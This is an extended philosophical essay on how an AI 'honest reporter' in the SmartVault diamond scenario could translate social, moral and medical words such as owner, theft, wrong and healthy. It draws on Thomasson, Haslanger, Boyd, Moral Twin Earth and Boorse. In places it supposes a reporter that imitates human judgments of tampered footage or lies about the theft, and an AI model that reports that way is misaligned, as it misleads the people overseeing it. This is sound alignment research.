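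There is less room for this kind of mistake when the rule itself requires people to accept the particular thing, as in Thomasson's examples of presidents and marriages. A couple is married only if they, the official and the witnesses all accept that they are marrying. Ownership mostly doesn't require this acceptance. I can own a house that everyone believes belongs to my cousin, if the deeds are in order.

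People can also miss whole kinds of social fact. A recession depends on what people think and do about money, but not on anyone having a view about recessions. Thomasson calls kinds like recessions and racism opaque, and contrasts them with transparent kinds such as money, which exist only if people have beliefs about that very kind. A country could be in a recession before anyone had the concept, and economists could discover that it was. For opaque kinds, a model could accurately represent something important about a society that its members don't know.

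Even for transparent kinds, a group is protected from error only about the conditions it accepts as sufficient. It can be wrong about conditions it accepts only as necessary, and in its other beliefs about the institution. For example, people may believe that God appointed their king when he is king only because they accept him. Individual members don't automatically share the group's protection, so an employee can misunderstand the company's rules.

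It doesn't extend to outsiders either. A foreigner who knows nothing about dollars can point at a pile of them and coin a word for whatever has the same institutional features. That word refers roughly as the causal theory describes, and the foreigner could be wrong about everything those features involve. A model that answers questions about a company's property is in a similar position. It takes no part in accepting the rules, so it has to find out which rules the insiders accept, and it can make mistakes. But it can't overrule the insiders by appealing to some deeper nature of ownership.

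### Caroline's sofa

In *Against Artifactual Epistemic Privilege*, Verdejo (2014) argues that even an inventor can be badly wrong about her own invention. He adapts a story of Burge's. In a community that has never had sofas, Caroline thinks of a seat more comfortable than a chair or bench and bigger than an armchair. She builds one and calls it a "sofa". She leaves a note on it saying it is for sitting on, and dies before telling anyone about it.

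Verdejo describes two ways the story might continue. In the first, people believe the note, and soon most living rooms have a sofa. In the second, the people who find the object decide, in spite of the note, that it is a work of art or a religious artifact. They put it in a museum, and a school of artists makes copies, many of which would collapse if anyone sat on them. Verdejo calls these objects "safos". He assumes Burge's view that the concepts a person has depend partly on her social environment. There are no sofas in the second community, so he concludes that Caroline had no concept of a sofa, and that she made the first safo and wrongly believed it was for sitting on.

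This is a lot to accept. The two communities are exactly alike until Caroline's death, so what she was thinking about as she worked depends on what strangers did after she died. Verdejo accepts it because, he says, a social environment has a history and Caroline's was there all along. He admits there is a strong intuition that she made a sofa and other people misunderstood it, but he replies that anyone who says this has given up Burge's view. He is right, but some readers will take that as a reason to give it up, at least for inventors working alone.

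Verdejo also considers the reply that Caroline stipulates what a sofa is and doesn't defer to anyone. He agrees that Burge's view wouldn't apply to her in that case. But she would have the same authority over any word she refused to be corrected on, including words for things she didn't make, so her authority wouldn't come from being the maker.

The objection is about makers and doesn't affect Thomasson's argument about institutions. If anything, it makes artifacts look more like institutions, because people in the second community settle what the object is by agreeing about it. Verdejo points out that Thomasson later moved in this direction. By 2014, she held that makers typically intend public norms to govern how their products are treated.

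### Haslanger's hidden types

On Thomasson's view, a group decides what counts as one of its institutions. Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, argues that a group may not know what its own social words refer to. Some people had objected that race and gender can't be social categories because most speakers think of them as natural. She replies that externalism, the view that what our words mean depends partly on things outside our heads, applies to social words too.

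On the view she calls objective type externalism, people fix the meaning of a term by pointing to paradigms or in some other way. The term then applies to everything of the same objective type, even if no one can state the conditions for membership. The members of an objective type have more unity than a random or gerrymandered set. What they have in common can be a relation to other things, and they don't need to share an essence. High-school graduates, for example, are an objective type that is also social.

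Haslanger distinguishes three concepts, which can differ from one another. The manifest concept is the one people think they are applying, the operative concept is the one they apply in practice, and the target concept is the one that would best serve their legitimate purposes. Her first example is the word "tardy" at her son's school. Officially, any pupil who arrives after the 8:25 bell is tardy. But one morning her son told her not to worry, because nobody is ever tardy on Wednesdays. On Wednesdays, his teacher didn't hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period, and she marked everyone who had arrived by then as present.

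Another of her examples is closer to the courier case. Under an MIT rule, students can't receive an "incomplete" for a course unless they have submitted 80 percent of the work. Suppose many professors give incompletes to students who have submitted less, but each believes the others generally follow the rule. Then everybody is wrong about how the university uses the word. A model with access to all the grade sheets would detect this, but a human simulator limited to what any one professor knew would not.

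Haslanger doesn't think it is obvious which incompletes are real. Strict professors can say that the rule defines an incomplete and that incompletes given outside the rule were mistakes, while more accommodating ones can say that the practice shows what an incomplete is. Examining the paradigm cases won't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which cases those are. She thinks an obvious next step is to ask what an incomplete should be.

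This example is mostly consistent with Thomasson's view. The 80 percent rule states a necessary condition, which is the kind of condition she says a group can be wrong about. She also allows that a group can accept a condition through what it does, without explicitly believing it. If the professors' habit of giving incompletes for less work counts as accepting a looser sufficient condition, her principle implies that the accommodating professors are right. But it doesn't determine whether the habit counts as acceptance, which is what the professors disagree about.

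### Parents, lottery balls and McDonald's

Diaz-Leon (2012), in *Social Kinds, Conceptual Analysis, and the Operative Concept*, thinks that social words are much less like "water" than Haslanger supposes. The example is "parent", from a later paper of Haslanger's. A school sends memos to "parents" and holds a parents' night, and it intends both for whoever looks after the child, including grandparents and legal guardians. If asked, the school's teachers might define a parent as an immediate progenitor. Haslanger would say that they are really expressing the concept of a primary caregiver.

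Diaz-Leon replies that the teachers are just confused about which concept they are using. Speakers have a rough description of water as the stuff in rivers and lakes, and chemists find out what fits it, but there is nothing comparable to find out about "parent". If researchers studied the most widely recognised parents, they would probably conclude that what these people have in common is biological. Discovering that the school means caregivers requires looking at whom the teachers would count as a parent in actual and imagined situations, which Diaz-Leon regards as ordinary conceptual analysis.

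Diaz-Leon also thinks the comparison with arthritis doesn't help Haslanger. Burge's patient can't discover by reflection that doctors restrict "arthritis" to the joints, but a teacher who thought about her own memos could work out whom she meant by "parents".

This seems right about the teacher, but less so about the professors. Each of them could discover by reflection that he gives incompletes for less than 80 percent of the work, but someone would have to look at the records to discover that most of the others do too. So part of Haslanger's claim still holds.

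Diaz-Leon's further objection, which is harder to answer, is that any set of paradigms belongs to many types. This is the qua problem again, but here there is no chemical structure to solve it. Haslanger suggests specifying the kind of type we are interested in, or else choosing the most objective type that the paradigms share. But people disagree about what makes one type more objective than another, and on some views physical types would always be more objective than social ones. In practice, someone has to choose both the paradigms and the relevant type, and Diaz-Leon argues that the choice will have to rely on speakers' judgments about cases.

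If Diaz-Leon is right, the honest reporter could learn what a social word applies to by working out how competent speakers would classify fully described cases. This resembles ARC's suggestion about predicting people's answers to hypothetical questions, but it differs from human simulation because the speakers would know all the facts of the case.

Bach (2016), in *Social Categories are Natural Kinds, not Objective Types*, makes the opposite objection to Haslanger, that her standard for an objective type is too low. By that standard, the things exactly one mile from her dog's nose form an objective type. So do the balls a lottery machine picks at random, because the machine picked them. Members of such a type share a property, but not for any common reason, so we learn little about the rest by studying some of them.

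Bach prefers instead to treat social categories such as men and women as natural kinds with historical essences. The members of a historical kind resemble each other because people or processes copied them from one another or from a common source, as with species, McDonald's restaurants and performances of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". A history of copying can be hidden and still explain why the members are alike, which Schwartz's opponents needed and lacked. Bach argues that people who want to fight injustice need categories that track such causes in order to predict the effects of intervening.

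Ownership might well be a historical kind in this sense, because companies copy their rules from other companies and legislatures copy statutes. Theft looks more like Bach's own example of a pathogen, which he admits is a useful category but not a natural kind. Streptococcus and tapeworms both cause disease, but not for any shared reason. Similarly, a pickpocket and a cattle rustler may have learned to steal independently, with no common source. Bach also concedes that there is probably no real kind yet for "incomplete", and that it is then important to consider values when deciding how to classify people.

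### The signer who may have been an officer

To test these positions on variant B, suppose one of the company's rules appoints signatories for a year, and this signer's year ended at midnight. Under another rule, officers stay in post until someone replaces them, and nobody had replaced the signer. The rules don't specify whether a signatory is an officer. If signatories are officers, the signer still had authority, the transfer was valid and the diamond has a new owner. If they aren't, the company still owns it.

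A description of the sort Schwartz has in mind for "owner", such as "whoever holds valid title", is true of the owner on either reading, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Saying that "owner" names a kind, as Bianchi can, doesn't settle the choice either, because one kind includes people who got their title from a signer like this one, another excludes them, and nobody has ever had a reason to prefer one to the other.

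Thomasson's principle works well for questions that the rules cover, but it shouldn't decide the others by default. Applying it here means asking which conditions the company accepted, and the sentences the company accepted fit two different sets of conditions. Under the principle, the signer is authorised only if they meet a condition that the company accepts as sufficient. If no such condition covers this signer, they had no authority. But the same principle applies to "lapsed". If the company accepts no condition on which this signer's authority lapsed, it didn't lapse. The signer had authority the day before, so it must either have continued or lapsed, and the principle seems to rule out both.

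In a note on contracts, Thomasson suggests a way to fill some of these gaps. H. L. A. Hart had argued that no list of conditions defines a contract, partly because so much depends on precedent. She replies that the accepted condition can itself refer to judgments, so that something is a contract if people judging by the accepted rules would regard it as one. In the signer's case, this gives a definite answer only when competent judges would agree.

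Verdejo's treatment of Caroline suggests looking to the future instead. If the company decides next month that signatories are officers, then perhaps the signer had authority all along. But then an honest reporter would have to forecast that decision to say who owns the diamond tonight. It seems more natural to say that the company will be settling an open question, and may choose to backdate the answer.

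Haslanger's view helps the honest reporter most here, because it gives the model something to look for in the company's records. Suppose the archive shows that eleven earlier signatories signed papers after their year had ended, and that the company honoured all of those papers. Nobody on the staff remembers this, and they all assume that authority ends with the year. The model then has a good case that the company's operative concept of authority covers the signer, and it can tell the staff something true and surprising about their own rules. A strict colleague could still insist that the company honoured those papers by mistake, as the strict professors do about incompletes.

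If the archive contains no earlier case of this kind, the past transfers fit both readings equally well, so looking for what they have in common won't help. Knowing where the company copied its rules from won't help either if no other company has had to apply this one. Diaz-Leon's method is to describe everything to competent speakers and ask them, but they may disagree. Bach would probably treat it as he treats "incomplete" and ask which rule would be better. A board could reasonably discuss that, but the reporter can't find the answer among the model's beliefs.

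"Theft" may be easier to apply than "owner". If every condition the group accepts as sufficient for theft includes a dishonest intention, and nobody in variant B had one, then by Thomasson's principle there was no theft on either reading of the rules. The honest reporter can answer "no" even though it is unclear who owns the diamond. But if, under the company's security manual, any unauthorised removal counts as theft, and the staff mean the word that way, then whether there was a theft is as open as who owns the diamond. So the honest reporter would also have to know which group's rules the staff had in mind.

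### What a story about pencils can establish

All these arguments rely on thought experiments, which are good at separating claims that usually go together. The Martian example shows that someone can refer to doorstops without knowing what they are for. It works even though no Martian has ever visited, as long as we agree about what "glug" would refer to.

It is much harder to learn from a story how people actually use a word. Putnam and Nelson tell very similar stories about pencils, in which the things on our desks aren't the writing implements we thought we had made. Putnam says that pencils would have turned out to be something surprising, and Thomasson says of Nelson's case that there would be no pencils. Both are competent English speakers, and neither has misunderstood the story. Each reports a judgment that fits a theory about artifact words, so the judgment isn't strong independent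 evidence for that theory. Haslanger complains about this habit, writing that philosophers must do more than trot out their own intuitions about how "we" use a concept.

If we found out that pencils were organisms, we would probably go on calling them pencils, since we would still need a word for them. But people would say the same thing whether they were keeping the old meaning or adopting a new one, so even if everyone agreed with Putnam, it would be unclear which meaning they had in mind. This worry is smaller when Diaz-Leon asks how teachers would apply "parent" in imagined situations, because those situations are close to ones that teachers already deal with.

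The verdicts that matter most for an honest reporter are about realistic cases, like the signer's, that the existing rules don't settle. Experiments can test how large numbers of speakers judge such cases. Speakers may turn out to be divided, and then the word would have no single use for the reporter's translation to match.

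## Arguments about moral words

Lawyers from two countries may define theft differently, and each can be right about their own law. If they disagree about whether a taking was theft, they can stop arguing once they notice that they had different statutes in mind. Moral arguments rarely end like that. When two people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, neither will accept that both are right and merely use "wrong" for different things. But an honest reporter that translates "wrong" by looking at how each group uses the word might tell them that they are both right.

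Some naturalist moral realists nevertheless think that moral words get their reference much as "water" does. Naturalist moral realists hold that moral facts exist, belong to the natural world, and don't depend on what anybody thinks of them. If they are right, the reporter can handle "wrong" much as it handles "water", by working out which property has been guiding people's use of the word and finding that property in the model's ontology.

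### How a property can regulate a word

The best-known proposal of this kind is in Boyd's *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). Roughly, a term t refers to a property k if and only if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say using t approximately true of k (definition quoted in Geirsson's *Moral Twin-Earth and Semantic Moral Realism*, 2005). Boyd's examples of such mechanisms include fairly accurate ways of recognising easy instances of k, passing on roughly true beliefs about k, and deferring to experts on k. When these are in place, Boyd says k regulates the use of t. His account doesn't rely on anything like Kripke's baptism. For "good", he expects k to be a cluster of natural properties that tend to occur together.

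This gave naturalists an answer to G. E. Moore, who had argued that "good" can't mean "pleasant" because it is always an open question whether a given pleasure is good. Before modern chemistry, it was also an open question whether water was H2O, even though it was. On Boyd's view, people could similarly discover what goodness is, even though the definition of the word wouldn't tell them.

The requirement that use tends towards the truth over time matters for a reporter. Suppose people watch footage and label the acts they see as wrong or not wrong. The immediate cause of each label is how the footage looks, so on a crude causal theory "wrong" would refer to looking wrong on camera, and the human simulator would be the correct translator. Boyd's definition avoids this as long as people withdraw a label when they learn that the footage was faked, because their use then tends to become true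 of the act itself.

Geirsson thinks Boyd's theory still gives the wrong answer in Kripke's own cases. If explorers found reptiles that looked just like tigers, the properties that regulate our use of "tiger" would include the ones these reptiles share, so Boyd would have to count them as tigers. I expect Boyd could resist this, because people who examined the animals would stop calling them tigers, and that correction is the kind of tendency his definition refers to.

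But the critics dispute this reply's assumption that examining what we call "wrong" would turn up something, as examining tigers does.

### Moral Twin Earth

In *Troubles on moral twin earth*, Horgan and Timmons (1992) attack Boyd's proposal with a variation on Putnam's thought experiment. They take Boyd to hold that each moral term refers to the one natural property that regulates people's use of it.

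Suppose that on Earth this property is consequentialist, so that people's use of "right" follows whatever produces the most happiness overall. Moral Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth, and its inhabitants also have a word "right". They use it to think about people's well-being, they are normally disposed to do what they call right, and they give it special weight in deciding what to do. But their use follows a deontological property, such as being an act whose principle one could will as a universal law. The argument then goes as follows:

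1. If the causal theory is true, "right" refers to one property on Earth and to another on Moral Twin Earth.
2. In that case, the two words differ in meaning.
3. If they differ in meaning, Earthlings and their twins can't really disagree about what is right.
4. But they can.
5. So the causal theory is false of moral words.

Suppose an Earthling says it is right to kill one innocent person to save many, and a twin says it isn't. According to the causal theory, both statements could be true, because the act may produce the most happiness and still break the twins' rule. Horgan and Timmons find it much more natural to say that the two have different moral beliefs.

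Once visitors to Putnam's Twin Earth learn that the twins use "water" for XYZ, they and the twins have nothing left to argue about. But on Moral Twin Earth, even if both sides learned exactly which property regulates each of their moral words, they would still argue about whether to kill the innocent person.

Elliott and Isserow (2024), in *Moral Kombat*, describe a different set of aliens, who call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise and say that doing "obligatory" things promotes fat loss. These aliens seem to be talking only about exercise. Their word sounds the same as ours, so the difference must come from the role a word plays in people's decisions and in how they treat each other. That role seems to guide our translation of "right" more than any cause does.

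Most realists agree that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way. Horgan and Timmons also argue that if this connection between moral and non-moral facts is objective, there should be an explanation for it. The causal theory would have explained it by identifying goodness with a natural property, and would also have given the reporter its translating function for "good".

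### One theft and five operations

This problem could arise for the reporter without aliens. Suppose a company trains its reporter on labels from two English-speaking offices, North and South. North's use of "wrong" follows property W, which an act has if it leaves people worse off overall than something else the agent could have done. South's use follows property R, which an act has if it violates somebody's rights. Most acts in the training data have both properties, like robbing a shop, or neither, like paying a bill.

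Then someone steals the diamond from the SmartVault. The owner is rich and never looks at it, the thief spends the money on life-saving operations for five strangers, and nobody else is hurt. Everyone in both offices would agree this was theft, but North would say it wasn't wrong and South would say it was. The model has a variable for W and another for R, and both are accurate, assuming it is clear what counts as being worse off, which people also dispute.

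If the reporter follows the causal theory, it answers "no" when North asks whether the theft was wrong and "yes" when South does, and both answers are true. A director who sees both answers will want to know which office is right. The reporter can only work out what regulates the director's own use of "wrong", and that may not settle the question, because the director may have learned the word from people in both offices.

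Pooling the labels doesn't help, because neither property alone regulates the pooled use. On the theory that Horgan and Timmons attribute to Boyd, the word would then refer to nothing. Boyd later allowed that if two communities developed incommensurable ways of achieving human goods, "good" might partially denote each version. The director's question would then have no determinate answer. A reporter trained on the pooled labels would give an answer anyway, probably the answer of whichever office supplied more of them. The number of labels from each office would explain the reporter's answer, but nobody would accept it as a reason to think the theft was or wasn't wrong.

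Geirsson quotes David Brink, another naturalist, as saying that if causal history fixes reference, people ought to settle moral disputes by investigating what those who introduced the words meant to pick out. Brink thinks people should settle them by moral reasoning, so he revised Boyd's account. In his version, a moral word refers to the property that a speaker's use of it would depend on if the speaker's beliefs had reached equilibrium, after testing principles against actual and imagined cases and adjusting both.

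### Where the argument would end

Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd didn't need to revise his definition, because it already takes future use into account. If the two communities' uses of "good" converge as they go on reasoning, and not through luck or bias, then the same property was very probably regulating both uses, and the communities merely had competing theories of it. Similarly, Boyd thinks that Newton's followers were talking about mass all along, even though they were badly wrong about space and time. If the uses do converge in this way, the causal theory implies that the two communities disagree.

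If the two communities never converge, a realist has to say that at most one of them is on the way to the truth about goodness. Väyrynen considers three explanations for the other's failure. The word "good" may not play the same role there, but the impression that the communities share a subject relied on that role. Too many of the community's initial beliefs about goodness may have been false, which would be surprising because people in both communities encounter acts with both properties every day, whereas nobody on Earth had ever encountered XYZ. Or its methods of reasoning may be unreliable about goodness, in which case it may be reasoning reliably about something else. Väyrynen concludes that in each case we can no longer be confident that the two communities mean the same property, so there is no clear intuition for the theory to contradict.

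The half of this reply about convergence is good and fits some real history. Boyd interprets past disagreements over slavery and the divine right of kings as cases where self-interest and other biases held back one side. The other half is less convincing. Suppose North and South keep reasoning for a century, testing their principles against cases and listening to their critics, and still disagree about the diamond. We could say that one office's methods were unreliable only if we knew which office had reached the wrong answer, and that is the moral question they started with.

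The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) makes a similar argument against naturalists in general. People could probably reach several coherent moral views by careful reflection, depending on where they started. A naturalist could stipulate that only suitably sensitive reasoners count, but that already assumes which view is correct. If the two worlds are otherwise equal, nothing in either favours one view over another.

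Merli (2002), in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, is more optimistic about agreement. He thinks Horgan and Timmons haven't described their example fully enough, and that it loses its force once the details are filled in. Their argument requires the two planets to hold different moral theories even after unlimited reflection. But few theories may survive that much criticism, because views that mix consequentialist and deontological ideas tend to be unstable. The two planets might therefore reach the same theory from very different starting points.

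If the planets did end up with different theories, Merli thinks we should trust our improved selves. They would have considered and rejected the twins' theory, and he thinks they would deny that the twins mean the same thing by "right" as we do. We should then give up our first impression that they do. This advice has an odd result for the two offices, because each office's improved members would say that the other office had never been talking about wrongness, and a reporter that followed them would have to agree with both.

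To use any of these accounts, a reporter would have to predict what moral conclusions people would reach if they knew all the facts and weren't biased. Human simulation, by contrast, predicts only what people would conclude from the footage. A capable model might be able to do this harder task. If North and South would eventually agree, the reporter could give an answer that perhaps neither accepts today. If they wouldn't, Boyd's definition gives them different translations. Väyrynen's reply makes this less of a problem for the theory, but it doesn't make the theory more useful to the director.

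### Whether the impression of disagreement is evidence

Dowell (2014) argues in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* that we should give no weight to our intuitions about the story. When Putnam's readers refuse to call XYZ "water", they are using a word of their own language, and knowing how to use it might give their refusal some authority. Readers of Moral Twin Earth have to judge whether a word in a language that nobody speaks means the same as an English word. Dowell sees no reason why competent English speakers should be good at this. People who use "elm" perfectly well may not know which similarities in use would make a foreign word mean the same.

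Dowell supports this with research on how children learn words. The average child learns about 60,000 words by the end of high school, many of them after a single encounter. A blind child may recognise water by its feel and taste, while a sighted child who lives by the ocean may rely on other signs. Both count as competent with the word "water" because they can communicate with other people about water. Children also learn moral words early, and it is hard to believe that they must first learn to compare English with imaginary languages.

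As an alternative, Dowell adapts Ruth Millikan's theory of meaning. On this theory, a word stays in use because it does something for speakers and hearers, and it refers to whatever it had to correspond to to do that. Millikan's example is the beaver, which slaps the water with its tail to warn other beavers. The splash means danger because hiding only helps the others when there is danger. It still means danger even though most splashes are false alarms. Millikan doesn't treat moral words this way, but Dowell argues that naturalists could, and that an impression of disagreement with the twins would then be no guide to what either word means.

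The variable in a model that best predicts a beaver's splash is probably whatever startles beavers, which isn't the same as danger. Likewise, the variable that best predicts when people say "wrong" needn't be what the word refers to. The reporter would have to find out which property had to be present for calling things wrong to benefit people. Since W and R have nearly always occurred together, the history of the word may not settle which one it refers to, which is the qua problem again.

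Dowell's objection also depends on the twins being imaginary. North and South speak the same language, contradict each other, and offer each other reasons. Linguists treat such ordinary use as evidence, so the disagreement within the company is harder to dismiss than the one between planets.

Geirsson (2003), in *Moral Twin Earth*, gives plainer reasons for distrusting the story. Horgan and Timmons change the properties behind a whole family of words, whereas Putnam changes only the molecular structure of a liquid. Moral properties also matter so much to us that we may find it hard to be objective about them. Finally, Horgan and Timmons stipulate that a property "causally regulates" the twins' words, which on Boyd's theory already implies what those words refer to. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the intuitions against Jorn Sonderholm's separate attempt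 to debunk them. Experiments are needed to find out how widely other people share those intuitions.

### Disagreeing without a shared meaning

Geirsson has the impression that the words on the two planets refer to different properties and that the speakers can disagree anyway. He explains this by distinguishing what a phrase refers to from what someone uses it to refer to. Suppose I say at a party that the man drinking a martini is over six feet tall. I mean Phil, but his martini glass contains water, and the only man drinking a martini is standing behind him. You know whom I mean and reply that Phil is shorter than that. We disagree about Phil's height although my phrase refers to somebody else. Scientists even had serious disagreements about phlogiston, which doesn't exist.

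Similarly, a visitor to Moral Twin Earth could decide to use "right" for whatever property the locals use it for, and then argue with them about which acts have it. This shows that people can disagree when their words differ in meaning, so Horgan and Timmons can't simply assume otherwise. But it doesn't explain the disagreement Horgan and Timmons described. The visitor came with an objection to what the twins do, and she stops expressing it when she adopts their word. North's staff won't feel they have answered South by agreeing to talk about rights violations.

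A reporter that relied on Geirsson's distinction would have to find out what the person asking intends to talk about. This is often possible with Phil, because the speaker could point at him. The director can point to the theft but not to the property he has in mind, and he may have neither W nor R in mind.

David Copp, whom Geirsson also discusses, instead proposes a looser standard for translation. Copp thinks two words can have the same meaning without the same reference if they play the same role. He compares translating a word to finding someone who looks enough like you for a police lineup, rather than your identical twin. By this standard, the twins' "right" is a good translation of ours. Geirsson objects that the twins' "water" would then translate ours too, despite the difference in chemistry. Copp's standard may be the best available for people trying to understand a foreign moral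 code, but it is risky for a reporter, because a translation that keeps a word's role and changes its reference can turn a true answer into a false one.

Elliott and Isserow go further and argue that genuine disagreement depends on people's attitudes, not directly on what they say. They defend analytic naturalism, the view that "right" refers to whatever best fits the role our shared moral thinking gives it. On their account, two communities with different moral theories can mean different things by "right" and still genuinely disagree.

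This would let the causal theory withstand the Moral Twin Earth objection. But a translation can then be right about what each side refers to and still hide their dispute. If the reporter tells North that the theft wasn't wrong and tells South that it was, each office may believe that the reporter has taken its side. Both would understand the situation better if the reporter told each office that the answer applied that office's own standard and that the other office's standard gave the opposite result.

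### Properties that attract words

According to reference magnetism, a word refers to the most eligible property that fits its use well enough. Some properties are more eligible than others because they mark real divisions in the world. "Gold", for example, refers to the element, and not to the element plus whatever lumps of fool's gold people have mistaken for it. If wrongness were much more eligible than anything similar, both offices' words could refer to it. In that case, the offices would really disagree about the diamond, and at least one of them would be mistaken.

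This reply best preserves what people seem to be doing when they argue about morals. But the reporter would need some measure of eligibility, and it is unclear where to get one. A model might represent W with a single variable and R with thousands of scattered ones, but that could reflect how its designers trained it more than any division in the world. If eligibility instead means closeness to basic physics, neither overall welfare nor rights looks like a promising candidate.

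Eligibility may also be irrelevant to the question the offices are arguing about. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane 2026) repeats an example of Matti Eklund's in which two communities have different words for "tasty". One community's word picks out a more fundamental property, perhaps because everything the community likes contains a certain chemical element, but this doesn't show that it has better taste in food.

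Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains the stable reference of "wrong" differently. He combines assumptions about what people really ought to do with radical interpretation, the view that people's thoughts are about whatever the best interpretation of those people assigns to them. Suppose, for instance, that the best interpretation is the one on which people's reactions are most reasonable, and that blaming people is reasonable only for wrong acts. Then a concept that people use to decide whom to blame is about wrongness, even if they often misapply it.

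On an account like this, the reporter has to do some moral thinking before it can finish translating. To choose between W and R, it would have to determine whether it is reasonable to blame a thief who saves five lives, and it couldn't determine that from the causes of anybody's labels.

### What to do about what we ought to do

Clarke-Doane's paper comments on Timothy Williamson's book *Good as Usual* (2025) and was written for a meeting of the American Philosophical Association. Williamson argues that people often express truths that don't depend on anyone's mind when they talk about what is good or what they ought to do, and that they know many of these truths. He isn't troubled if two communities' evaluative words pick out different properties, because both communities could be stating such truths. Clarke-Doane agrees with all this but thinks it leaves out what matters in practice.

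He imagines someone who knows everything about what we ought to do and what we "ought-twin" to do, where "ought-twin" stands for the property the twins' word picks out. We ought to kill one person to save five, and we ought-twin not to. This person still has to choose. We ought to be guided by what we ought to do, but we also ought-twin to be guided by what we ought-twin to do. Knowing exactly what every word refers to wouldn't settle the choice, and neither would reference magnetism.

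One response is that there is no further choice, because knowing what you ought to do already means having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settled" means here. If it stands for a factual relation, the twins have a corresponding relation of their own, and the problem returns. If it means that the person has made a commitment, then the commitment, not the knowledge, settled the question.

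Clarke-Doane's example can seem artificial, because few people would feel torn between what they ought to do and a property that only aliens care about. The director's position is more ordinary, since he takes both W and R seriously. Even proof that his word "wrong" had always referred to W might leave him wondering whether to let the thief go.

Clarke-Doane also doubts that we need to know moral facts to decide what to do. To decide whether to help a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but we don't have to check that helping would be good. If that is right, a reporter could give people most of what they need for a decision without translating any moral words.

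### If "wrong" refers to no property

Decades before Moral Twin Earth, R. M. Hare used disagreement between communities to argue against descriptive accounts of moral words. As Merli summarises the argument, if "good" were mainly descriptive, groups with very different standards for applying it couldn't really disagree, and they plainly can. Hare concluded that "good" is mainly evaluative. Expressivists such as Allan Gibbard have developed related views. On a simple version, to call a theft wrong is to express condemnation of it, or a plan not to do such things. North and South disagree because South condemns the theft and North doesn't. W and R explain when each office condemns things, but no property is the meaning of "wrong".

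This easily explains the disagreement. Expressivists have more trouble explaining sentences such as "If the theft was wrong, the company should report it", since someone can say this without condemning the theft. They have proposed various solutions, which are still disputed.

Merli suggests a compromise in which "morally right" describes a natural property and the "last ought before action" expresses a decision. He notes that people can use the same description to recommend opposite things. I might call a trip financially crazy to persuade you to stay at home, or to encourage you to be reckless and go. On this view, the reporter could state the moral facts and leave the decision to the director, but it would still need to know which property "morally right" describes.

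If expressivists are right about "wrong" itself, there is no correct function from the model's beliefs to an answer, because the answer doesn't describe anything. The reporter could still lie by telling the director that nobody had taken the diamond, that the owner had agreed, or that the operations had never happened. Both offices respond to these facts, and a human simulator that had only seen tampered footage would get them wrong.

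A bare "yes" or "no" is harder. If the model had moral attitudes of its own, a reporter could sincerely express them, but a system that predicts footage might have none, and the director may not want its opinion. The reporter could instead say that the theft is wrong by South's standard but not by North's. That is a factual claim about the offices, and it can be true even if both offices believe that nothing happened because they saw only the tampered footage.

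Such an answer leaves open whether the theft was wrong. An expressivist would say that it omits no fact, and that the director now has to take a position. A naturalist would say that it omits the fact he asked about. To supply that fact, the naturalist would have to show that "wrong" refers to W, to R, or to some third property that both offices have been tracking badly.

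## Theories of health, harm and safety

"Healthy", "harmful" and "safe" clearly describe something, though people can argue about whether "wrong" does. A doctor who calls a patient healthy, for example, can be mistaken about the patient's liver. People also use these words to evaluate, since hardly anyone is neutral about being healthy or coming to harm. If we could separate the facts from the evaluation, an honest reporter could find the facts in the model and learn from its questioners how they evaluate them. Philosophers of medicine, statisticians and computer scientists have all tried to separate the two, and the statisticians and computer scientists have defined harm precisely enough to calculate with.

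### Tuberculosis and disease

Names of particular diseases can work like "water". Doctors recognised tuberculosis by the cough, fever and wasting until bacteriologists identified the bacterium that causes it in 1882. If the causal theory is right, the name had applied to infection with that bacterium all along. Someone who carries it but has no cough has latent tuberculosis, and someone wasting away from lung cancer doesn't have tuberculosis, whatever doctors in 1800 would have said. Other names, such as Burge's example "arthritis", cover inflammations with several causes and little in common except that they affect the joints.

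"Disease" is looser still. Tuberculosis is an infection, scurvy is a lack of vitamin C, haemophilia is usually an inherited fault in clotting, and a tumour is the patient's own cells growing out of control. Nothing visible under a microscope unites them, so anything they have in common must be more abstract, such as their effect on how the body works.

*Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) builds a definition on this idea. Leaving aside injuries that the environment inflicts on everybody, Boorse says that a disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below the level typical of the species, and that health is the absence of disease. Someone whose kidneys filter much less blood than other people's has a disease, even if nobody minds. Boorse claims that judgments about health are therefore as free of values as any other statement about biological function. A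 reporter could then answer "is he healthy?" by comparing the man's organs with everyone else's.

The trouble is deciding who "everyone else" is. Boorse compares people with others of the same age and sex, so an eighty-year-old's heart can be normal even if it would be alarming in a twenty-year-old. But a heavy drinker's liver may work about as well as other heavy drinkers' livers, and we wouldn't call it healthy for that reason. Statistics about livers don't give us a reason to group people by age but not by drinking. Kingma (2007) argues in *What is it to be healthy?* that Boorse therefore can't claim that empirical facts alone determine who is healthy. Critics add that the definition looks circular if we must already know who is healthy to choose the groups.

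Boorse's defenders reply that the charge of circularity sets too high a standard for a theory, and that scientists can justify a choice of groups without appealing to personal or cultural values. That may be right about heavy drinkers, but it is less convincing about age, since Boorse himself has considered treating normal ageing as pathological. That change would make millions of people count as diseased without any change in their bodies. A reporter that has every measurement still needs a group to compare the patient with and a threshold for how far below typical counts as diseased.

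### Dysfunction that does someone harm

Another objection, from Lennart Nordenfelt, is that Boorse's definition makes a single dead cell a disease, since one part of the body has stopped working. Jerome Wakefield avoids this by defining a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. A part or mechanism is dysfunctional when it fails to do what natural selection designed it to do, and the dysfunction is harmful if it is bad for the person by the values of their society. A dead cell is a dysfunction, but it isn't a disorder because it harms nobody. Being unable to read because nobody taught you is harmful, but it isn't a disorder either, because no mechanism has failed.

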